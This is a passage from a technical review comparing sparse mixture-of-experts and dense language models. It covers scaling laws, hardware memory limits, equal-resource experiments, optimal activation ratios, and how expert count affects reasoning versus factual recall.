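Ludziejewski and colleagues concluded, as a rule of thumb, that a sparse model with up to eight experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens, where E is its number of experts. This gives the sparse model more compute than the dense one. A four-expert model with 1.1 billion total parameters would train on 32 billion tokens, using about 50% more compute than the dense model, whereas equal compute would allow only 20.7 billion tokens. The researchers chose this version of the rule because it is simple and conservative.

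"Compute-optimal" also has an unusual meaning here. The best dense models in the table above train on only five or six tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20. These dense models are under-trained by that more common standard, so beating them is weaker evidence for sparse models than it seems.

### Why longer training favours the dense model

The sparse model's handicap in size stays the same however long it trains, but its advantage in data shrinks along with both data terms, so the handicap eventually exceeds the advantage. The next table shows the law's predicted losses for the three 1.1B models. In each row, all three use the same compute, so the two-expert model trains on 1.6 times as many tokens as the dense one and the four-expert model on 2.6 times as many.

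| Dense model's tokens | Dense | Two experts | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.666 | 2.653 | 2.641 |
| 22 billion | 2.555 | 2.549 | 2.546 |
| 45 billion | 2.490 | 2.488 | 2.490 |
| 100 billion | 2.427 | 2.429 | 2.437 |
| 1 trillion | 2.291 | 2.306 | 2.328 |

At 20 tokens per parameter (the second row), the sparse models are still ahead. The dense model overtakes the four-expert model at about 45 billion tokens and the two-expert model at about 65 billion, or 40 to 60 tokens per parameter. The real runs stopped before either point. The longest run of the four-expert model corresponds to 12 billion tokens for the dense model, and that of the two-expert model to 32 billion.

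A limit on memory has the same effect, because a developer with a large budget and a small card can only use the extra budget to train a small model for longer. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for three common hardware setups: a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, a data-centre card with 80, and a machine with eight such data-centre cards. The memory has to hold the weights, at two bytes each, and the stored attention data for 16,000 tokens of text.

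| Compute (operations) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 (dense) | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 (dense) | 1 (dense) | 16 |

The largest dense model that fits on the 24 GB card under these assumptions has about 7 billion parameters. At 10²³ operations, it would train on 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 360 per parameter. The largest for the 80 GB card has about 27 billion parameters and would train on about 230 tokens per parameter at 10²⁴ operations. Developers already train small dense models on more tokens per parameter than that. Llama 3 8B, with about 1,900, is well inside the region where this law favours dense models.

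The dense entries in the table are far from certain. The largest runs used to fit the law took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10²³ is nearly 200 times as much and 10²⁴ nearly 2,000 times. No run went much beyond 70 tokens per active parameter, and the team reports that the law fits less well for heavily over-trained models. The predicted margins are also thin. At 10²³ operations on the 24 GB card, the law predicts that the dense model's loss is only about 0.003 below that of the best two-expert model, which is less than the law's typical error of 0.0039 on runs left out of the fit.

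A later experiment suggests that dense models regain the lead only after much longer training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileMoE*, fitted the same kind of law to models for phones. They used 0.3 to 0.9 billion active parameters, up to 32 experts and 100 to 500 billion training tokens, so most of their models trained for far longer relative to their size. With 5 × 10²⁰ operations, sparse models had a lower predicted loss than dense ones whenever the device had more than 0.25 gigabytes for the model.

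At the four bits per weight that Chen and colleagues assume, 0.25 gigabytes holds at most 500 million parameters. A dense model of that size would train on about 330 tokens per parameter, while the earlier law predicts that the dense model starts to do better at 40 to 60. The phone models are better evidence about long training, because the fit includes such runs, but weaker evidence about large models. For a phone with 5 gigabytes available, the best number of experts was eight.

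Even in the phone study, more experts were not always better. Its longest training comparison gave every model 0.3 billion active parameters and 500 billion training tokens. The models with eight and 16 experts finished with similar losses, and the model with 32 had a higher loss.

### Holding size, compute and text equal

The 1.1B sparse models were trained on more text than the dense model they were compared with. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Li and colleagues who wrote *Slicing and Dicing*, tried to remove that advantage too. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, on 50 trillion tokens altogether.

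The researchers first searched for a good sparse design. The best one had a dense first layer, a shared expert in each remaining layer, and a moderate number of active experts. They also tuned the depth and width of the dense models to make the comparison fair.

Next they fixed the total size and the compute and varied the activation ratio, which they define as the share of non-embedding parameters that are active. They measured the error in bits per character, which is the usual loss converted to base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters instead of tokens. The next table shows some of the results at 2 billion parameters, with each model using about 9 × 10²⁰ operations.

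| Active share | Training tokens | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 541 billion | 0.5048 |
| 15% | 375 billion | 0.4896 |
| 20% | 299 billion | 0.4857 |
| 35% | 180 billion | 0.4892 |
| 51% | 129 billion | 0.4933 |
| 100% (dense) | 65 billion | 0.4921 |

The best sparse model activated about 20% of its parameters and beat the dense one by 0.0064, or 1.3%, after training on 4.6 times as many tokens. Models that activated 9% or 11% of their parameters lost to the dense model despite training on even more tokens, so extra tokens can't compensate for too few active parameters.

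Li and colleagues also trained the dense model with 1.75 times the compute, partly because real hardware runs sparse models less efficiently. This lowered its error to 0.4808, better than any of the sparse models. Interpolating between the two dense runs suggests that the dense model would need about 1.4 times the original compute to close the 0.0064 gap with the best sparse one. That is far below the efficiency leverage of 7 that Tian and colleagues predicted for a sparse model with no limit on total size. Most of that leverage therefore seems to depend on storing more weights.

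Without the additional tokens, the team's sparse models did worse than the dense one. When the models with 7 billion parameters all trained on 130 billion tokens, the sparse one with 20% active had an error of 0.4703, the one with 53% active had 0.4664, and the dense model had 0.4594. Ternovtsii and Bilak saw the same order in their much smaller models. At equal total size and with equal training tokens, then, routing does not beat using every weight on every token. But the sparse models come close with a fraction of the compute, and training them on more tokens with the compute saved can make up the difference.

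### How well trained were the dense models?

At 7 billion parameters the sparse model appears to win by much more, though the dense models trained for very different lengths relative to their size. The sparse model's error was 0.4543, compared with 0.4736 for the dense model with equal compute, and it also beat a dense model with almost twice the compute.

| Total size | Dense model's tokens per parameter | Dense | Best sparse | Difference |
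|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 30 | 0.4921 | 0.4857 | 0.0064 |
| 3B, sparse model repeats its text | 19 | 0.4833 | 0.4757 | 0.0076 |
| 7B | 10.5 | 0.4736 | 0.4543 | 0.0193 |
| 7B, sparse model repeats its text | 10.5 | 0.4736 | 0.4590 | 0.0146 |

The sparse model's lead grows as the dense model gets less text per parameter. Ludziejewski and colleagues' law implies this pattern, since longer training favours the dense model. Total size also changes from row to row, so these results can't separate its effect from that of text per parameter. The table therefore isn't enough to conclude that sparse models pull further ahead as they grow.

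Li and colleagues state that their dense models trained on at least 20 tokens per parameter, and they criticise other studies for relying on under-trained models. But according to their list of runs, the equal-compute dense model with 7 billion parameters trained on only half that. The dense model that trained on 20 tokens per parameter used nearly twice as much compute. The sparse model beat that one too, by 0.0051, which is the more convincing result. No dense model trained on more than 53 tokens per parameter, so the experiments don't test the range where the joint law predicts that a dense model would win.

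### What "strictly equal" covers

Li and colleagues trained the sparse and dense models on about the same collection of text, but let the sparse model make several passes over it. The dense model with 7 billion parameters read 68 billion tokens once. The sparse model with 20% of its parameters active read the same amount of text 4.65 times, which took the same compute. Sparser models could make more passes with the compute they were given, up to 8.3 for the sparsest model with 3 billion parameters.

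Repeating the text raised the sparse 7B model's error from 0.4543 to 0.4590, but this was still well below the dense model's 0.4736 and about equal to the 0.4594 of the dense model with almost twice the compute. At 3 billion parameters, however, the sparse model that made 8.3 passes over its text had an error of 0.4916, worse than the dense model's 0.4833. That model activated only 8.5% of its parameters, and models that sparse had also done worse than dense ones at 2 billion parameters with fresh text, so repetition was probably not the main reason.

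"Strictly equal" means that the two models match in total parameters, training compute and amount of distinct text. The number of tokens processed differs by design, and training time may also differ. The comparison leaves out the sparse model's advantage after training, when it uses only about a fifth as many operations per token.

A few passes over the same text seem safe, as Muennighoff and colleagues found for dense models. With two passes over half as much distinct text, the best 7B sparse model had an error of 0.4549, almost as low as with all-new text. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) warn, in slides of the same title for a talk at the ICLR 2026 conference, that performance falls sharply after three passes. The winning run in the strict test made more than four passes, so it won even though repetition had somewhat hurt its performance.

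The slides also show how much text the strategy needs at the largest sizes. By Li and colleagues' estimate, a sparse model with a trillion total parameters, 100 billion of them active, would need 200 trillion training tokens to match a dense model of the same total size trained on 20 trillion. Even with five passes over the same text, that requires 40 trillion distinct tokens, more than the roughly 36 trillion that Qwen3-30B-A3B processed in pretraining.

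### The benchmark scores are less convincing

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B models and tested them on 16 benchmarks. In their main comparison, the dense model used 5.45 × 10²¹ operations and 130 billion tokens of distinct text, while both sparse models used 2.86 × 10²¹ operations. This difference in compute makes the test harder for the sparse models, but the scores don't directly measure how the models compare with strictly equal resources.

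| Test | Dense, 130 billion tokens once | Sparse, 316 billion tokens once | Sparse, 68 billion tokens 4.65 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 31.26 | 32.92 | 24.57 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 58.02 | 60.01 | 56.07 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.34 | 15.54 | 11.22 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.56 | 21.34 | 21.95 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 35.98 | 35.58 | 48.94 |
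| Average of all 16 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 20.5 |

When trained on fresh text, the sparse model scored higher than the dense one on 12 of the 16 tests and used about half the compute. This fits its lower error in bits per character. But all the scores are low, because 316 billion tokens is a short training run for a model of this size. On MMLU, the dense model scored only six points above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Neither model solved even 2% of the problems from LeetCode, a programming site. Scores this low are a poor guide to how the two models would compare after longer training.

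The sparse model trained on repeated text scored at the level of guessing on MMLU. It did worse than the dense model on 11 of the 16 tests, better on four, and equally well on one. The two sparse models have the same design and processed the same number of tokens, so the loss of eight points on MMLU must come from the smaller amount of distinct text or from chance variation between runs. Their errors in bits per character differ by only 1%, so that measure does not reveal the drop. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the model trained on repeated text did slightly better.

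Li and colleagues report that repeating text preserves reasoning and even improves it after fine-tuning. In these scores, the improvement comes entirely from MuSR, where the repeated-text model gained 13 points. On the other two reasoning tests, it did worse than the sparse model trained on fresh text. Without MuSR, its average over the other benchmarks is 18.6, compared with 19.9 for the dense model and 21.1 for the fresh-text sparse model.

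The evidence that a sparse model beats a dense one under strictly equal conditions is therefore its lower error in bits per character. It is unknown whether this advantage would carry over to useful skills, because the scores don't include a dense model trained with the same compute on the same text.

### Is 20% always the best active share?

Li and colleagues found that models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters had the lowest error when about 20% of their parameters were active. They concluded that the best share does not depend on model size, and that it is a misconception that sparser models are always better. Many current models are much sparser, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 8.6% of its parameters active.

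The finding applies only when total size is fixed. A sparser model then has fewer active parameters, and its only advantage is that it can train on more tokens, so at some point further sparsity must hurt. When developers can add experts freely, the optimum disappears, as Sarkar and colleagues found at every compute budget they tried, so a developer with memory to spare has no reason to aim for 20%.

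Li and colleagues disagree mainly with Abnar and colleagues, who also studied models of fixed total size and found a best level of sparsity. In Abnar and colleagues' experiments, however, that level rose with model size and fell with training compute. Li and colleagues object that these models were trained with too little compute for their size, and attribute their own result to longer training and a better design.

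The two results conflict less than this exchange suggests. Li and colleagues used about three times as much compute when they moved from 2 to 7 billion parameters. According to Abnar and colleagues, the larger size should favor a sparser model and the extra compute a denser one, so the two changes should partly cancel out. Their loss formula, described in the previous section, gives the best active share for each of these experiments if we assume that the active share of parameters equals the active share of experts.

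| Total size | Compute (operations) | Best share measured | Best share by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 20% | 20% |
| 3B | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 19% | 17% |
| 7B | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 20% | 13% |

The formula agrees with the measurements at 2 billion parameters and gives a somewhat sparser optimum than the measurements at 7 billion. With only the compute used for the 2B models, the formula would put the best share for the 7B models at 8%, which is 12 percentage points lower than at 2B. The extra compute used for the 7B models raises it by about 5 points.

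At 7 billion parameters, the measurements count against the formula. It predicts that a model with 20% of its parameters active will have about 0.2% higher loss than one with 13% active, but in the experiment its loss was 0.8% lower. The optimum is also fairly broad. Among models trained on repeated text, those with 16%, 20% and 26% active had errors within about 0.002 of each other.

Training settings may explain part of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues set learning rates using a law based on total parameters and tokens but not sparsity. At 2 billion parameters, it gave the sparsest model a learning rate 62% higher than the densest mixture-of-experts model's, because the sparsest one trained on more tokens. By Tian and colleagues' law, which includes sparsity, the rate should have been about 38% lower. If that law holds for these models, the sparsest models' learning rates were much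 too high, which would make 20% look better than it is relative to 10%. This is an inference, since Tian and colleagues used a different optimiser and did not rerun the experiments.

The results above the 20% optimum have another weakness. At 2 billion parameters, the models with 27%, 44% and 58% of their parameters active had eight large experts per layer, while most of the others had more than 80 small ones. In the team's earlier test at 27%, small experts did better than large ones, so the 27% model might have done better with small experts. However, the 7B models all had small experts, and they also did best at 20%.

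Zhao and colleagues reported higher best shares, which also fall as models grow. Their results don't settle this dispute, because they held the number of training tokens fixed instead of the compute.

Training models of one size on very different compute budgets would settle more than testing more sizes. Li and colleagues varied the budget at 2 billion parameters and saw no shift in the best active share, but their budgets covered a narrow range and the shares they tested were widely spaced. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Abnar and colleagues' formula gives a best active share of 8% with 9 × 10²⁰ operations and 21% with ten times as many. If Li and colleagues are right, it should be about 20% at both budgets.

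## Do the gains hold for reasoning as well as for knowledge?

Adding experts improves a model's recall of facts more reliably than its reasoning. Recall depends mainly on total parameters, so a sparse model can recall almost as many facts as a dense one of the same total size. Reasoning depends more on the amount of computation per token. In one large set of experiments, reasoning got worse beyond a certain number of experts, but those models had very little training text for their size. In experiments with plenty of text, extra experts improved reasoning too.

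### A puzzle that extra experts cannot solve

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argues that experts improve memory more than reasoning. It begins with two theorems about one-layer transformers.

The first theorem concerns a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The model receives a list of the lines and must determine whether a path of exactly two steps connects two given points, meaning that they have a neighbour in common.

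The start's neighbours appear in one part of the text and the end's neighbours in another. Attention has to combine both in a single vector before the feed-forward layer can compare them. For a graph with |*V*| points, the answer can depend on about |*V*| bits of information, one for each possible neighbour, but a vector of width *m* can carry only about *m* log *N* bits, where *N* is the length of the text. If the vector is too narrow, some of the information is lost, and adding experts can't recover it because the router and the experts receive only that vector.

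A dense model of width |*V*| can solve the puzzle. A mixture-of-experts model with *K* experts of width *m* has about *K* × *m*² parameters, so if it has the same total size as the dense model, its width is only |*V*|/√*K*. With 100 experts, that is a tenth of the dense model's width. Once the number of experts exceeds roughly (log *N*)², the sparse model is too narrow to solve the puzzle.

This result is more about width than about sparsity. The proof doesn't restrict the computation after attention, so a dense model with an equally narrow vector would also fail, even with an enormous feed-forward layer. By this argument, adding experts without changing a model's width neither hurts nor helps it on the puzzle.

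The second theorem concerns pure memory. The model has to learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of *n* random sequences. A sparse model can divide them among its experts, so that each expert memorises about *n*/*K* labels. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its active parameters number

$$\frac{n}{K} + Km$$

where the first term is the expert and the second is the router. The sum is smallest when *K* is √(*n*/*m*), which makes it about √(*nm*). A dense model needs about *n* parameters, all of them active. For a billion sequences and a width of 1,000, the sparse model would have about a thousand experts and a few million active parameters, compared with a billion for the dense model.

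The sparse model saves computation but not storage, since it still needs about a billion parameters in total. There are 2ⁿ ways to label *n* sequences, and a model with *W* weights of *c* bits each can represent at most 2^(*cW*) different functions, so the stored weights limit what either kind of model can memorise.

Both theorems apply only to models with one layer. Real models have dozens, and can pass partial results from one layer to the next or write them out as text and read them back. The memory theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The theorems give a reason to expect a difference between memory and reasoning, but experiments have to show whether it appears.

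### Phone books and shortest paths

Jelassi and colleagues tested both reasoning and knowledge in 12-layer models. The dense models differed in width, and the sparse ones had 8 to 64 experts and used two for each token.

For the memory test, the models learned phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries, each pairing a made-up five-letter name with an eight-digit number. Each model's score was the size of the largest book for which it recalled at least 90% of the numbers exactly. Sparse models matched dense ones with the same total parameters, even when running only 2 of 64 experts. The paper reports that a sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many, or about 420 million. However, the dense models it lists are at most 1,024 wide, which implies fewer than 100 million parameters.

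The reasoning test trained models on a million graphs, then had them write out the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 points. Wider dense models did consistently better, but adding experts did not consistently help. Accuracy correlated much more closely with active parameters than with total parameters.

All the sparse models had the same depth and used two experts per token, so width alone determined their active parameters. The test therefore can't show whether finding paths requires wide vectors, as in the theorem, or more computation per token.

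### Reasoning at equal size and at equal loss

Jelassi and colleagues found the same pattern when they pretrained models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of more ordinary text. They trained one set of models on educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematical text.

On five tests of world knowledge, such as TriviaQA, sparse models scored about as well as dense models with the same number of total parameters, but they did worse on nine tests of common sense and five of mathematics. Dense models usually do better when total parameters and training text are equal, so the knowledge result is more surprising than the reasoning result.

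A comparison of sparse and dense models at equal perplexity on held-out text gave a milder result. The two did about equally well on common sense and mathematics, and the sparse models did better on knowledge. Lowering the loss by adding experts therefore helped reasoning about as much as lowering it by the same amount with a larger dense model, and it helped knowledge more.

Jelassi and colleagues also looked for signs that sparse models memorise mathematics instead of learning methods. They compared accuracy on 6,319 problems from the training text with accuracy on similar new problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap between the two accuracies was larger for sparse models than for dense ones, although both had trained on this collection of problems only once.

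Abnar and colleagues tested models with many levels of sparsity, first giving each a few worked examples of the task. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, accuracy closely followed pretraining loss, whatever the sparsity. On reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD, which ask questions about a passage, sparser models did slightly worse than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suggest that sparse models may do too little computation per token for these tasks, but say this needs further analysis.

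The two studies appear to disagree about knowledge only because they tested different things under that name. Abnar and colleagues measured knowledge with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the science questions in ARC. Jelassi and colleagues counted ARC as common sense and measured knowledge with questions that require recalling a specific fact.

### How many facts does each parameter hold?

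Ordinary benchmarks don't show how much a model has memorised, because nobody knows how many facts its training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) avoided this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they could calculate exactly how many bits of information the text held.

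Experts that are idle on a given token are nearly as good at storing facts as weights that run on every token. The sparse models had 32 experts per layer and about 11.3 times as many total parameters as active ones. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, a dense model stored about 2 bits per parameter, 1.3 times as much as the sparse models stored per total parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, the dense model stored about 1 bit per parameter, 1.5 times as much as the sparse models.

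A 35B-A3B model has a similar ratio of total to active parameters. If it lost the same share of its capacity, it could store as many facts as a dense model with 23 to 27 billion parameters. The estimates of its dense equivalent based on overall performance were lower, at 10 to 22 billion.

This is a large extrapolation from small models trained on random biographies. The absolute capacity would certainly differ for web text. When seven eighths of the training text was irrelevant biographies, a dense model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, with each of those facts appearing 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li do not report how sparse models perform when trained on such text, so the ratio of sparse to dense capacity might change as well.

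Tests of released models also support the link between factual knowledge and total parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Among 41 sparse models with published sizes, the logarithm of total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for the logarithm of active parameters.

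The way Li chose the questions may exaggerate this difference. Li used six reference models, ordered by size, to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not. Two of the reference models were sparse, with 235 billion and 1 trillion total parameters but at most about 33 billion active ones. Both ranked above a dense 32B model, so the filter removed questions on which the dense model did better, which favours total parameters as a predictor. The finding still agrees with the biography experiments, which had no such filter.

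Li also found no clear evidence that newer models are better at factual recall than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy at a given total size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual capacity per parameter had doubled every three and a half months, a rate reported for general capability. Better training has helped small models catch up in reasoning much more than in factual recall.

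### When more experts make arithmetic worse

Nakamura and colleagues tested reasoning across a wider range of sparse designs. Their models had 16 layers and varied in vector width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), experts per layer (8 to 256) and experts used for each token (2 to 16). Every model in the main experiment trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

Adding experts while keeping width and the number of active experts fixed kept lowering the loss on both training and held-out text. Accuracy on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose steadily. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, accuracy first rose and then fell while the overall loss was still improving. The same happened on GSM-Plus, a set of variations on those problems. Removing GSM8K problems and synthetic text based on them from the training data lowered the scores but did not change the pattern.

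In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code, accuracy on two programming tests fell after the number of experts passed a certain point, as it had in mathematics.

Researchers have classified HellaSwag differently. Nakamura and colleagues treated it as a memory test, while Jelassi and colleagues included it among the common-sense tests on which sparse models did worse than dense models of equal total size. The evidence for a decline in reasoning therefore comes from mathematics and programming, not from every task that researchers have called reasoning.

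The sweep also showed that, at equal training loss, models that ran more experts per token did better at mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of active experts separately from width, so their result is better evidence that computation per token helps than the shortest-path test is. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per *total* parameter, but models that ran more experts did better at the same ratio.

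The first pattern conflicts with the equal-perplexity comparison by Jelassi and colleagues, in which sparse models were no worse than dense ones at mathematics. The second pattern may explain the conflict, because their largest models had 2.1 billion parameters and trained on about 30 tokens per parameter, so none had fallen below the ratio at which scores peaked.

### Too sparse, or too little text?

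All the models in the main sweep trained on 125 billion tokens, so adding experts made a model sparser and also left it with fewer training tokens per stored parameter. The next table uses the published dimensions to show how much this ratio fell.

| Width | Total size with 16 experts | Tokens per total parameter | Total size with 128 experts | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.5B | 250 | 3.3B | 38 |
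| 1,024 | 1.8B | 69 | 13B | 10 |
| 2,048 | 7B | 18 | 52B | 2.4 |

These numbers help explain why extra experts hurt some models and not others. Nakamura and colleagues found that sparser designs still did better at mathematics when the models had few active parameters, but denser ones did better when the models had many. If two experts run on each token, all three models with 128 experts are equally sparse. But the narrowest was trained on plenty of text for its size, while the widest had about an eighth of the 20 tokens per parameter at which scores peaked. If sparsity itself were harmful, there would be no obvious reason for the harm to depend on width in this way.

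*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) found gains in reasoning rather than a decline when text was plentiful. Its models had 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion active parameters and were trained on 100 to 500 billion tokens. The sparsest had 16 times as many experts as they ran on each token. At equal training compute, adding experts raised the average score on two reasoning tests, GSM8K and BBH, at all three sizes.

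When trained with 5 × 10²⁰ operations, sparse models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters on this average if they had at least eight times as many experts as they used for each token. That much compute is enough to train the sparse models on about 280 billion tokens but the dense one on only 83 billion, so the extra text probably accounts for part of the lead. It can't account for the gains from adding experts at a fixed active size, because models with the same active size and compute train on the same number of tokens.

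The 0.3B model that runs one in eight of its experts stores 1.3 billion parameters, so it trained on more than 200 tokens for each. This fits the explanation that reasoning declines when training text is scarce. However, Chen and colleagues tested nothing sparser than one active expert in 16, while Nakamura and colleagues went as far as 2 in 256. Ling-mini-beta, which was sparser than any of Chen and colleagues' models and trained on 57 tokens per total parameter, had mixed scores on reasoning tests.

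Nakamura and colleagues also trained one of their models for longer, with a width of 2,048 and 2 of 16 experts active.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Training on eight times as much text nearly doubled the TriviaQA score but improved mathematics much less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that reasoning was limited by a shortage of training text, because the additional text was mostly general web pages, and the longer run contained only about twice as much mathematics as the shorter one. The model also started near 20 tokens per parameter, where scores had peaked, so there was no decline for more text to reverse.

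Training the 128-expert model on a trillion tokens would be a better test, because it would then have about 19 tokens per total parameter instead of 2.4. If it still did worse at mathematics than the 16-expert model trained on the same text, sparsity itself would be the more likely cause.

The models with the most experts still had the lowest loss on held-out text, so even if they were short of text, they were not under-trained in the usual sense. They seem to have used their extra weights mostly to memorise. Similarly, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that among models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, sparser ones overfitted more when trained repeatedly on the same text, and that this pattern followed total rather than active parameters. The programming models in the sweep had made four passes over their Python code, so repetition may have contributed to their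 decline.

The sparsest models might also have done somewhat better with a lower learning rate. Nakamura and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all designs in the main sweep, but the law that Tian and colleagues fitted implies that a model with 2 of 128 experts active should have a rate about 25% lower than one with 2 of 16. In a side experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, lower learning rates gave better mathematics scores at equal training loss.

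The decline most likely occurred because the models had too little training text for their total size. Nakamura and colleagues expect that a larger training corpus could make sparser models the best choice for reasoning as well. Their warning matters most to developers who have little text or want very large models. It is less relevant to a model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or almost 1,200 per total parameter. Released models with about 3 billion active parameters do reason well.

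### Does more computation at answer time help?

If sparse models reason less well because they compute less per token, longer answers might make up for it. Abnar and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with released Qwen1.5 models. They used dense models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and one sparse model with about 2.7 billion active parameters.

The experiment controlled how much reasoning the models wrote out by putting ten solved problems in the prompt and varying the length of the solutions from about 5 to 100 words. Longer examples led to longer answers, and accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length. The 14B model improved from 20% to 70%, but the 0.5B model only from 1% to 5%. The sparse model gained more accuracy per additional word than the dense models' results would predict for its number of active parameters.

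That does not show that writing out the reasoning compensates for sparsity. Larger dense models also gained more per word than smaller ones, so the sparse model may have behaved like a dense model with more parameters than its active count, which its additional stored weights could explain. One sparse model is also not enough to establish a general difference.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether extra computation could reverse the decline in their models with too many experts. They had each model attempt every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Separately, they trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions to GSM8K training problems. Both methods raised accuracy, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. Reinforcement learning on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result.

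As the researchers increased the number of attempts, the decline shrank in models that ran eight experts per token but grew in those that ran two. Running more experts at answer time than in training sometimes improved the first attempt, but with repeated sampling the number used in training was still the best.

The two studies' results are compatible. Abnar and colleagues compared a sparse model with dense ones and made each answer longer. Nakamura and colleagues compared sparse models with one another and used most of their extra computation for repeated attempts, which don't let a model take more steps in any one solution. A sparse model can benefit greatly from written reasoning and still do worse than a less sparse model with the same training.

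Written reasoning improves factual recall only slightly. Li compared 30 models with and without a mode in which they write out their reasoning before answering. This mode raised accuracy on factual questions by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and the benefit disappeared for the most obscure facts.

A model can also do more computation per token without storing more weights by passing each token through the same layers several times, which Chen and colleagues call looping. They compared a looped sparse model with an ordinary one that had about twice as many active and total parameters. They trained both on trillions of tokens, using roughly equal compute. With four passes through its middle layers, the looped model used about 1.5 times as much computation per token as the larger one.

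| Test | Ordinary, 0.6B active, 2.9B total | Looped, 0.3B active, 1.3B total |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.7 |

Repeated computation let the looped model reason about as well as the larger one despite having fewer weights, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was almost a third lower. The looped model had fewer active parameters as well as fewer total parameters, so this experiment alone can't show which difference caused the weaker recall. The phone-book and biography experiments suggest that it was the total.

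## What do released models show?

Released sparse models with 3 to 4 billion active parameters often score about as well as dense models with 12 to 30 billion on exam questions, mathematics and short programming problems. They tend to fall further behind on long tasks that involve tools. These comparisons are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because two released models usually differ in much more than their architecture.

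Developers rarely publish their training data, and many do not even give the number of tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026), on a family of open models from Google, lists web documents, code, images and audio as training data, but its account of pretraining gives no token count. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, can also change scores a great deal. A developer may even start from another company's model. The Russian company Yandex built its previous large model by continuing to train Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, according to *Yandex's AliceAI Is an 80B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026).

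Such differences can let a small model match a much larger one without any experts. Gemma 4 E2B is a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters, not counting large embedding tables. According to the Gemma Team, it roughly matches the older Gemma 3 27B, which is also dense. E2B scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions (60.0 against 67.6), but higher on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition (37.5 against 20.8). E2B writes out its reasoning before it answers, which Gemma 3 was not designed to do. If E2B had been a sparse model, readers could easily have mistakenly credited its experts for these results.

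The best evidence comes from sparse and dense models that one developer released in the same generation, because they probably share much of their data and post-training, although the developer may have trained them for different lengths of time. Early comparisons were less controlled. For example, Mistral reported that its 2023 sparse model, Mixtral 8x7B, with about 13 billion active and 47 billion total parameters, outperformed another company's dense model, Llama 2 70B, on most tests.

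### Sparse and dense Qwen models

Alibaba has released pairs of sparse and dense models in several generations of Qwen. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-14B. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the sparse model scored 70.9 on AIME 2025 and the dense model scored 70.4. Without written reasoning, the sparse model scored 33.2 on a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic and the dense model scored 33.0. The sparse model has about twice as many parameters in total as the dense model, but only 3.3 billion are active, less than a quarter of the dense model's size. It trained on about 36 trillion tokens, far more than any model in the controlled experiments.

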